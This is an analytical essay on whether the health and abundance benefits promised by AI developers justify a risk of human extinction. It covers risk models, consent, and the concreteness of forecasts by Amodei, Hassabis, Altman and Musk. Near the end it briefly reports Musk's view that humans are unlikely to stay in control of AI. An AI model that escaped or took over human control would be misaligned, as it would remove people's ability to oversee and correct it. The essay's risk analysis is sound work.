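Abundance alone therefore does little to justify a risk of extinction, so most of the developers' justification has to come from cures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In Jones's model, either figure is too high if AI brings only 10% growth and gamma is 2 or 3, but both are acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. That is a demanding condition,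 because AI would have to prevent half of the deaths that would otherwise happen at each age, and go on doing so.

The effect of caring more about the future also depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption and gamma is 2. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if it does. The second result depends partly on his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year, he finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

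Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research. It might be best to delay AI until researchers could reduce the risk no further, and only then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Houlden (2024), in an extension also titled *The AI Dilemma*, added the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best under some assumptions.

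### Spending to reduce the risk

In his later paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety policy. By that standard, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States' annual gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

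In his main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even so, the best policy would be to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Since these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in the other third, typically because the risk was tiny or money could do little to reduce it. None of these simulations gave any weight to future people. Counting one future generation the size of today's would raise the figure in the main example from 15.8% to 29.5%.

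In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it ignores people who might live in the distant future. They think democratic governments can't base their policy on concern for those future people, because that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

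This limits the net-benefit defence. Even if cures were worth a 10% risk of extinction, a company would not be justified in taking that risk if affordable safety work, like the blood test for the heart drug, could have cut it to 5%. Jones doesn't expect companies to do enough of this work without intervention, because their actions have "huge externalities". A company that spends an extra billion dollars on safety pays the whole cost, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

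### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rest on judgement about systems that don't exist yet, because there are no previous extinctions to count in the way a drug regulator can count deaths in a trial. The break-even gain rises from 2.1 years at a 5% risk to 4.4 years at 10%, the survey's two medians, and to 13.3 years at 25%.

The calculation is useful even when the risk is uncertain, but developers cannot simply assume the lowest figure. Someone who thought the risk was equally likely to be 1% or 25% should treat it as 13%, and would need a gain of six years to justify taking it. The case for going ahead is fragile, though, if it holds at 5% and fails at 15%, because no experiment can yet show which figure is closer to the true risk.

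Another problem is that companies profit from taking the risks they estimate. Amodei's 25% is well above the medians in the survey, even allowing for the wider range of disasters he has in mind, so it is not the low figure that a conflict of interest might be expected to produce. If there is bias, it may affect less visible judgements, such as how much danger the next model adds or whether its safeguards are good enough. Häggström worries that Amodei is prone to motivated reasoning, more from ambition and a desire for glory than from greed, but offers little direct evidence about Amodei's motives.

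Even an honest executive might accept too much risk. Suppose that success would give everyone ten extra years of life. For a person with 40 years left, this is worth up to a 20% risk of dying in a catastrophe. An executive of the same age would also become rich and famous, and might value this as much as another 20 years of life. He would then accept a risk of up to 43%. He would die in the catastrophe like everyone else, but he would have more to gain from success.

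Amodei has argued that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of AI behaviour turn out to be wrong. This may be true, and practical experience is relevant. Häggström replies that if this experience shows that the most pessimistic predictions are wrong, Amodei should explain in detail how. Without that explanation, outsiders have to take the word of someone who wants to go ahead.

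### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. If the driver had jumped without asking, he would have wronged his passengers even if the car had landed safely.

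The example shows that passengers have a say in risks to their own lives, but not that the gamble is a bad one, since the benefits of AI could be vastly greater than five minutes saved. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

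He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This objection applies particularly to Bostrom's comparison with surgery, because surgeons normally need their patients' permission. A developer of superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including healthy children and people who had refused, and would make a fortune if the operation went well.

Häggström suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. His guess is not based on a survey, and someone with a terminal illness might well answer differently.

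Defenders of rapid development can reply that holding AI back also imposes deaths without consent. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, and writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". If a halt delayed a cure by five years, patients would die waiting for it, for the sake of other people's safety and without being asked. A rule against exposing anyone to a greater chance of death without their agreement would therefore seem to forbid both building AI and stopping it.

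This is a good answer to anyone who demands unanimous consent, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the developers. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A company kills people if it lets a lethal virus escape, but not if it abandons a promising drug that might have saved lives. Deaths during a delay also count against it only if frontier AI would have prevented them, which is true of at most some of the 170,000 people who die each day.

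Even someone who gives both kinds of death equal weight needs a further reason to let companies decide. When a government chooses between a flood barrier and a new hospital, some people may die whichever it builds. No resident has a veto, but residents can vote the government out or challenge it in court. A farmer in Kenya has no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI, although an AI catastrophe could kill her as easily as it could kill their employees.

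Häggström's majority would be hard to obtain because no institution can hold a worldwide vote. Governments could act for their citizens through laws and treaties, but this would give little voice to people under dictatorships. Bostrom warns that a government moratorium might become permanent or shift development to less careful developers. Those dangers are good reasons to design a public decision carefully, and voters might even choose rapid development. Dying patients who wanted a cure and companies could both argue for that, but the companies would not make the final decision.

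## How concrete the promises of cures and faster science are

At a 25% risk of extinction, people alive today would need to gain 13.3 years of life on average to break even. Nobody can compare that figure with the slogan "AI will cure cancer", which doesn't specify how many years of life people would gain or when.

A fully concrete promise states an outcome, an amount, a date, its conditions and a result that would show it false. Suppose a health minister promises that a screening programme will cut deaths from bowel cancer by 20% by 2032, provided that at least 60% of the people invited attend. In 2033 anyone could look up the attendance and the number of deaths. She would have broken her promise if 70% attended and deaths fell by only 5%, but not if only 30% attended, because her condition wouldn't have been met.

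Concreteness is different from boldness. The minister's promise is modest but concrete, while "medicine will transform human life" is bold but vague. "Nobody will die of cancer in 2028" is both bold and concrete, and almost certainly false. A detailed description can also seem concrete without making any claim that a reader could check, as when a novelist describes the colour of the robots in a hospital of 2040.

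### The reasoning of *Machines of Loving Grace*

Most promises about AI and medicine are a sentence or two long, but Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives an argument that readers can follow and dispute.

Amodei starts by asking what would still hold science back if intelligence were plentiful. If an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps, which economists would call a low marginal return to pilots. Amodei wants people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

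Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects these limits to slow AI a great deal at first and less over time, because AI could find ways around many of them. For instance, it might invent a cell test that replaces an experiment on live animals.

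He thinks that the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, but that a few discoveries overcome them. He estimates that there is about one such discovery a year and that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. For example, CRISPR lets scientists edit a chosen gene, and CAR-T therapy reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer.

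Amodei guesses that ten times as many of these discoveries would be possible with many more talented researchers, which powerful AI would in effect supply. He has several reasons. The same few people often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists could have made many of the discoveries earlier. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

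Amodei's central estimate is ten times the usual rate of progress for five to ten years, or 50 to 100 years of progress in total. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which shows how rough his central estimate is.

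### Whether ten times the discoveries means ten times the progress

The CRISPR example suggests that good ideas are scarce, since a cleverer observer might have seen its use years earlier. But Amodei chose his examples from discoveries that worked. Scientists may have had thousands of equally ingenious ideas that failed when tested. If so, more ingenuity would produce more failures as well as more successes, and people would need experiments to tell them apart. The same few researchers may also keep succeeding partly because early success brought them money and good students.

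The overall gain also depends on how the rest of biology responds. If major discoveries drive half of all progress and only that half speeds up tenfold, ten years would bring 55 years of progress, 50 from the discoveries and five from everything else. The gain would be much smaller if the two kinds of work had to happen in turn. If each year's progress takes six months of discovery followed by six months of testing, a tenfold speed-up cuts discovery to 18 days but leaves testing at six months, so ten years would bring only about 18 years of progress.

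Amodei argues that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. Critics in the drug industry find this step in his argument the hardest to accept, because much of what follows a discovery is testing in people.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In a discussion of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* on the internet forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without explaining why it would stop there. Amodei says in a footnote to the essay that AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because slow experiments and other limits will still hold science back. The commenter therefore thinks he underestimates how much extra intelligence can do in a laboratory or a hospital, while the drug industry thinks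 he overestimates it.

### The outcomes Amodei predicts

Amodei then lists what 50 to 100 years of progress might bring. His main medical predictions are:

| Condition | What he expects | What he is less sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Poverty may prevent eradication everywhere, and drug-resistant strains in hospitals may persist |
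| Cancer | Cases and deaths both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Prevention through embryo screening, and cures for most people already affected | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may take longest |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | He gives no figure |
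| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder |
| Ageing | A lifespan of about 150 years | People may not know within the ten years that they have achieved it |

He also expects people to gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, and says ordinary problems such as anxiety or poor concentration will become solvable.

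Amodei calls the essay a set of guesses about what might happen "if everything goes right". He says that the list is not based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

He thinks a 95% fall in cancer death rates is possible, a forecast specific enough to check against his own reasoning. He notes that these rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. So even if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, that trend would not produce the fall he forecasts. He may be right to expect AI to do better than the trend, perhaps through drugs that stop tumours as they begin.

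The forecast about ageing matters most to the net-benefit defence. If people alive today could expect another 75 years on top of their 40 or so, the simple break-even calculation would justify a risk of extinction of up to 65%. No other item on the list has a figure that would justify a risk close to that. But the ageing forecast also has the least evidence behind it. Amodei points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but admits that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, rather than from slowing ageing. He adds that some drugs make rats live 25% to 50% longer and that some turtles live for 200 years. These facts make a longer human life seem possible, but they are little evidence of whether AI could bring it about in ten years.

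### Three promises compared

Hassabis's promise in April 2025 was much briefer. Financial Express paraphrases him as raising the possibility of an "end of disease", or of cures for all diseases, within the next decade. Amodei's forecast in the November 2026 investor video was just as brief.

| | Amodei's essay | Hassabis's remark | Amodei's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A separate forecast for each group of conditions | An end of disease | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" |
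| Amount | 95% less cancer and a lifespan of 150, but no figure for most conditions | All diseases | None |
| Date | Five to ten years after powerful AI exists | By about April 2035 | Before November 2036 |
| Conditions | Powerful AI arrives and everything goes right | None in the paraphrase | "If we do this right", in a separate sentence |
| What would show it false | No stated test, though the cancer figures could supply one | No stated test | No stated test |

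The essay is the most specific of the three about outcomes, amounts and conditions, but the video sets a firmer deadline. Hassabis said only that his outcome was possible, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't happen. If he had predicted it outright, his claim would be the easiest of the three to disprove, because a single disease that was still incurable in 2036 would be enough.

Financial Express also reports that Hassabis has suggested AI could reduce a decade of drug discovery to a few weeks. The suggested saving is specific and large, but it applies only to the search for a drug, and patients also have to wait for the trials.

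### How the conditions changed

Two of the forecasts were stronger in the video than in the essay. In the essay, Amodei expected treatment for heart disease to improve, and he expected doctors to prevent Alzheimer's but not necessarily to reverse it. If prevention arrived in 2034, millions of people who already had Alzheimer's would still be living with it in 2036, so the disease would not yet be a relic.

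In the essay, Amodei imagined achieving the whole list 7 to 12 years later, between October 2031 and October 2036, and described this as consistent with an aggressive timetable for AI. "Less than a decade" from the video ends in November 2036, a month after that range. So investors heard roughly the same deadline without the warning that it assumed AI would arrive early. Amodei did present it as an opinion, by saying "I think".

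The essay counts its five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. According to Patel, in the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei thought that this was "just a few years away". If powerful AI arrived at the start of 2029, the five to ten years would end between 2034 and 2039, so the video's deadline would be met only if progress ran at the faster end of his range. If it arrived in 2033, the deadline would be missed even at the fastest pace in that range.

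A conditional promise can still be worth something. The minister's condition was fair because anyone could look up how many people had attended the screening. It is harder to tell when powerful AI has arrived. Amodei's definition helps by listing particular abilities, but experts could argue for years about whether a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. If there were a shortage of cures in 2036, his defenders could say that powerful AI had arrived only recently.

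The gravest risks Amodei worries about would also begin with powerful AI, so on his timetable people would live with them for five to ten years before they had all of its medical benefits.

In 2026 his wording also varied with the occasion. On 30 June he spoke alongside drug company executives at an Anthropic event. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*, he did not expect the compression of progress within the next two years and said only that it "might" come in a decade. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him at the same event: "I can't be confident, because we don't know the future, but I'm optimistic." In August he wrote on X that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and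 generate big bucks*. The prospectus, by contrast, mentions only "potentially curing" diseases. His beliefs may have stayed much the same, but an investor who watched the video and a scientist who attended the June event would have come away with different ideas of how likely the cures were.

### How much time faster discovery can save

Drug companies mostly object to the timetable rather than to the idea that AI is useful. Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* collects their replies to the video. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote on X that the forecast would be amazing if it came true but was "not likely". He said the slowest part of the job, the "long pole in the tent", was randomised proof in humans, which requires giving the drug to randomly chosen patients and comparing them with the rest.

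OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. The table assumes that finding a drug and testing it on cells and animals takes another five years, and that the regulator's review takes one. It shows how long patients would wait if discovery became ten times faster, and if trials and approval together also took only a year, as Amodei thinks they could for a very effective drug.

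| Stage | Today | Faster discovery | Faster discovery and trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, cell and animal tests | 5 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| Trials in people | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | 1 year, including review |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 1 year | – |
| Total | 13.5 years | 9 years | 1.5 years |

If scientists began looking for the drug in January 2027, it would reach patients in mid-2040 at today's pace. If discovery were ten times faster, the drug would arrive in January 2036, which shortens the wait by four and a half years, or a third. Instantaneous discovery would save only another six months. If discovery were ten times faster and trials were faster too, the drug would reach patients in mid-2028.

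With faster discovery alone, the drug would arrive ten months before the video's deadline. But this assumes that the search started almost at once, that animal tests also became ten times faster and that the first candidate worked. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), says only about 10% of drugs entering trials succeed. If the first candidate failed after five years of trials and scientists had to start again, they would miss the deadline by several years.

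Testing many drugs at once would help. If ten drugs each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 65%. If AI raised each drug's chance to 50%, at least one would almost certainly work. But drugs for the same disease often rest on the same theory. If ten Alzheimer's drugs all attack the same protein and that protein turns out not to cause the disease, all ten will probably fail.

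### Whether better drugs would make trials faster

In the essay, Amodei anticipates the objection about trials. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. When a drug works very well, he says, approval goes much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, and he says they could arguably have done it in about two.

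The statistics support him up to a point. Suppose half of the patients with a certain cancer survive for two years. By the usual standards, researchers would need about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that raises survival to 55%. If the drug raised survival to 90%, they would need only about 20 in each. A hospital could recruit 40 patients much sooner than a network of hospitals could recruit 3,000, and the difference between the groups might be obvious well before two years.

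However, a small trial would probably miss rare dangers. If the drug killed one patient in 500, a trial that gave it to 20 people would have a 4% chance of including at least one death, compared with 96% for a trial that gave it to 1,560. Doctors might accept that uncertainty in a drug for people who would otherwise soon die of cancer, but they should be much more reluctant to accept it in an Alzheimer's-prevention pill that millions of healthy people might take for decades.

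The Covid vaccines were also unusually quick to test. During a pandemic, many unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease within months, so researchers soon see whether the vaccine protects people. Testing a drug that prevents Alzheimer's only if people start taking it at 55, before any damage has begun, would take much longer. If most people who get the disease develop symptoms in their seventies, even a perfect drug would show little benefit for the first ten years.

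In an interview with Patel in early 2026, Amodei speculated that better drugs would shorten trials to about a year. Teslo replied that Amodei was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship medicines and wait to see whether side effects appear, however confident they are in the drug.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis. Scientists have a very good animal test for it, using rats without ovaries, and 84% of the large final trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with about 58% for drugs in general. Yet these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are uncommon and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development.

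The example shows that a drug can be likely to work and still take years to test. But it doesn't fully answer Amodei, who was talking about drugs with very large effects. Suppose 2% of patients have a fracture each year and a new drug prevents all of them. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the untreated group would have about 20 fractures after a year and the treated group would have none. That would be strong evidence, from far fewer people than osteoporosis trials now need. Teslo is therefore right about drugs that are somewhat better than today's, but Amodei has a good reply for drugs that work almost perfectly on diseases that occur fairly often. Neither can yet know how many of the drugs AI helps design will be of that kind.

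Ageing is the hardest case for Amodei, because a trial would have to show that people live longer. He agrees that this takes decades, and hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that would show early whether a treatment was slowing ageing. Regulators sometimes accept such a sign in place of the outcome. But according to Teslo, the effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and opaque. A very capable AI could analyse the data quickly, but only after the companies had agreed to share it.

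Slow trials also affect which diseases companies try to cure. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that private investment in research was 112% higher for blood cancers than for solid tumours. Regulators usually accept early signs of success for blood cancers, so the trials are shorter. If AI produced many good drugs but trials stayed slow, investors would probably favour the diseases with the shortest trials. Treatments for ageing, which would do more than any others to justify a risk of extinction, would come late.

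### The evidence offered against the timetable

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was blunter than Ricks and called timelines like Amodei's "complete BS". Kalinic reports that Leiden said Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies on roughly 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. This is stronger evidence than general doubt because Vertex had a reason to want the tools to work. But Kalinic doesn't say when the tests took place or how many drugs Vertex's own chemists would have found among as many compounds, and most compounds fail no matter who proposes them. The tests also involved existing tools, while Amodei's forecast is about a system that nobody has built.

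Other critics point to missing data. The computational chemist Rich Law replied on X that data exists for less than 1% of biology. Solomon, of the biotech company Immunai, told CTech that AI would produce so many candidates that companies would find it harder to decide which to test. He added that AI developers lack the blood tests, biopsies and long-term medical records that would help. Immunai works in this area, so Solomon has an interest in calling such data valuable, but Amodei also lists poor data among the main obstacles in biology. They disagree about how quickly AI could arrange to collect more.

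Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, said the video contained promises that "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". Holmes went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. The comparison is not evidence about how long cures will take. Holmes misled investors about an existing machine, whereas Amodei was forecasting what a future one would do.

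In October 2025, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, sounded more like the critics when he told SiliconANGLE (2025) that AI could not speed up clinical trials, although it could cut days of analysis and paperwork to minutes. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's claim, because Kauderer-Abrams was introducing a product for today's laboratories, while Amodei's one-year trials would depend on much better drugs. In September 2026, Kauderer-Abrams said that the final test in biology "is still and will be for a while in real lab work" (Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*).

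Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who spent three decades on the research behind the weight-loss drug Wegovy, took a middle position at the June event. She expected AI to help scientists choose better targets and design smarter trials, so that fewer drugs would fail. But Buntz reports that she made no promise about time and thought people would have to keep listening to Derek Lowe, a chemist known for his scepticism about AI in drug discovery, for probably another ten years.

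### What could be checked before 2036

Researchers can partly test Amodei's forecast before 2036 by counting major discoveries in biology. If he is right, the rate should rise from about one a year to about ten soon after powerful AI arrives, long before most of the cures reach patients.

In a July 2026 interview with the medical news site STAT, he said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around science. This is consistent with the essay, because he doesn't claim that powerful AI exists yet. But ten years of progress a year is the rate he predicted, so he has accepted a standard that others can later use to judge his prediction.

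The way laboratories use AI now is not a good guide to whether Amodei will meet it. Scientists at the Allen Institute, an American research centre, use agents built on Claude to analyse and annotate data and coordinate their work. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay inspired Anthropic's head of life sciences partnerships. But Amodei insists in the essay that he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out and invents new methods, not a tool for analysing data. Faster data analysis could save researchers years without raising the number of major discoveries above one a year.

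Major discoveries are not easy to count, because people often recognise their importance late. A biologist counting in 1990, for example, would have left out CRISPR. A panel of scientists could still agree in advance on what qualifies and recount each year. That would be much better than waiting until 2036 to debate what "relic" means.

In *AI #191*, Zvi reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027, and he thinks the figure should have been over 95%. If Claude made one such discovery a year and human scientists carried on as before, the yearly total would only double, and the discoveries Amodei hopes to fit into ten years would take about 50.

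## How concrete the promise of abundance is

Developers also promise abundance, which can mean at least three things. It can mean cheap machine intelligence, so that having a model write, reason or plan costs very little. It can mean high economic output, so that a country produces far more than it does now. Or it can mean that ordinary people can get the things they want, such as a flat near their work or a doctor's appointment.

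Cheap intelligence doesn't guarantee high output. If drawings and paperwork make up 5% of the cost of a house, an AI that does them for free makes the house only 5% cheaper, because the builder still has to pay for land, bricks and bricklayers.

High output doesn't guarantee that people can obtain goods. Suppose 100 farmers each grow and eat ten sacks of grain a year. Robots then triple the total harvest to 3,000 sacks, but five of the farmers own the robots and keep 2,500. The other 95 get about five sacks each, about half of what they had before. Sharing the harvest equally would solve that problem, but not every shortage. If a seaside town has room for only 1,000 houses and everyone's income doubles, buyers will bid up the prices and the same number of families will live there.

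OpenAI's definition of abundance covers only cheap intelligence. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar wrote that abundance means "intelligence that keeps getting more capable, more affordable, and more valuable" to its users. She had good evidence that it was getting cheaper, since OpenAI had cut the price of one model by 80% the day before, to 20 cents for reading a million tokens (words or pieces of words). But she added that customers want a finished job, so the cost that matters includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

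### Altman's "wildly abundant" 2030s

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He argues that a lack of ideas, and of the means to carry them out, has long held back human progress, and that with plenty of intelligence and energy, "and good governance", people could "theoretically have anything else".

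A concrete promise has five parts: an outcome, an amount, a date, conditions and a test. Altman gives an outcome, a loose date and a condition. He says "wildly" instead of giving an amount, and he doesn't say what result by the end of 2039 would prove him wrong.

Abundant intelligence is the easiest part of the promise to make concrete, because AI models have prices. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He noted that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He expects the cost of intelligence to end up close to the cost of the electricity it uses, and he put the electricity used by an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand queries would cost about five cents.

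The hardest problems are still expensive to solve. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), OpenAI spent about $10 million on computing for a single proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow. If prices kept falling tenfold a year, the same proof would cost $10,000 after three years, but by then researchers would probably be spending millions on harder problems. Altman expects demand to keep exceeding supply. According to 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, Altman told an audience at Stanford that computing power would stay scarce as long as AI kept improving. Intelligence could therefore become very cheap by today's standards while people still felt they didn't have enough of it.

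In 2022, Altman wrote that the fusion company Helion aimed to sell clean power at one cent per kilowatt-hour, but he gave no date for reaching that price. He wrote that Helion also aimed to be able to build enough plants within ten years to meet the world's current electricity demand.

"Anything else" is much vaguer, and Altman himself doesn't expect everything to become cheap. He expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically, but says the prices of luxuries and naturally limited things such as land may rise even more. A tenant whose phone gets cheaper while her rent doubles might be no better off.

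In *Abundant Intelligence*, an essay from 2025, Sam Altman gives a figure for the investment but says only "maybe" about the result. He suggests that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or else give every student on earth a personal tutor. He argues for building more data centres so that nobody has to choose between the two. An engineer can measure whether a data centre draws 10 gigawatts, but Altman gives no reason why that amount would be enough to cure cancer and five would not.

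### Altman's conditions

"Good governance" appears in brackets in the essay, but the promised abundance depends heavily on it. Governments decide who may build a power station and how much tax the owners of robots pay, and in the harvest example their decisions determine whether 95 people go hungry.

The condition is also hard to check. If most people were no richer in 2039, Altman could say that governments had managed AI badly, and he might be right. He used much the same condition at a company meeting in January 2026. According to Dagens' *Sam Altman says AI will make money worth more as prices collapse*, he predicted that AI would be "massively deflationary", meaning it would push prices down, and that it could narrow inequality, provided that governments avoided serious policy mistakes.

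Altman accepts that markets alone may not spread the gains. He wrote in *Three Observations* that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and that the balance of power between workers and owners of capital could easily go wrong. As a remedy, he has considered giving everyone on earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of AI. OpenAI acknowledged in an April 2026 policy paper that the gains might concentrate "within a small number of firms like OpenAI", as The Decoder reported. The paper's proposals included public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing them as "a starting point for discussion", so the promise that everyone will share in the wealth still depends on laws that nobody has written.

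The essay's second condition matters even more for the net-benefit defence. Altman suggests that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably do what people collectively want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. On that path, abundance comes after researchers have removed one of the main sources of catastrophic risk. A company that built superintelligence without solving alignment couldn't cite this promise in its defence, because the promise depends on solving alignment first.

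### Musk's universal high income

Musk promises more than Altman because he says people will receive the wealth. In April 2026 he wrote that "Universal HIGH INCOME" paid through federal cheques was the best response to unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). At the White House in September, he called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome and said jobs would evolve rather than disappear (Kanchwala, 2026, *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*). By November he called the income "universal extremely high income" and said a superintelligence could make you a castle "as a side project" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*).

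IBTimes UK noted that the remarks it had seen named no amount, date or source of funding. Musk had told The Economist in July that money would stop being important in 2036, according to *Elon Musk*, an Italian account on beppegrillo.it. That prediction is easier to check than a promise without a date, but if money no longer mattered, neither would a high income. Cheques to provide that income make more sense as a temporary measure, for the years when machines have taken many jobs but goods still have prices.

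Musk doesn't say how high a universal high income would be. Paying $100,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, more than the roughly $30 trillion the country produces in a year. If the economy grew by 10% a year for ten years, output would reach about $78 trillion and the payments would equal 44% of it. An income of that size is therefore impossible at today's output, but possible with enough growth and high enough taxes.

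Musk argues that a universal high income would not cause inflation because robots will increase the supply of goods faster than the government increases the supply of money. His conclusion follows if that premise is true. If the amount of money rose by half while the amount of goods doubled, and people spent their money as quickly as before, prices would fall by a quarter. The economist Sanjeev Sanyal rejects the premise and thinks the scheme would bankrupt any government that tried it (Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*). Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, is more sympathetic to giving people money, but calls the prediction about inflation possible and "wishful thinking". The prediction could also fail because of timing. If the cheques went out in 2028 and most of the robots arrived in 2033, prices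 would rise in the meantime.

The "universal" payments would be federal cheques for Americans, but a family in Bangladesh would share the risk of an AI catastrophe and might get none of the money. In the July interview, Musk also thought it "unlikely" that humans would be in control. Even Americans might then have anything they wanted only for as long as the machines kept providing it.

### "Too cheap to meter"

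Altman ends *The Gentle Singularity* by claiming that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". The phrase "too cheap to meter" comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told a meeting of science writers in 1954 that their children would probably enjoy electricity that cheap. He also predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives "as disease yields and man comes to understand what causes him to age". Apart from the sea travel, these predictions resemble recent promises by AI companies.

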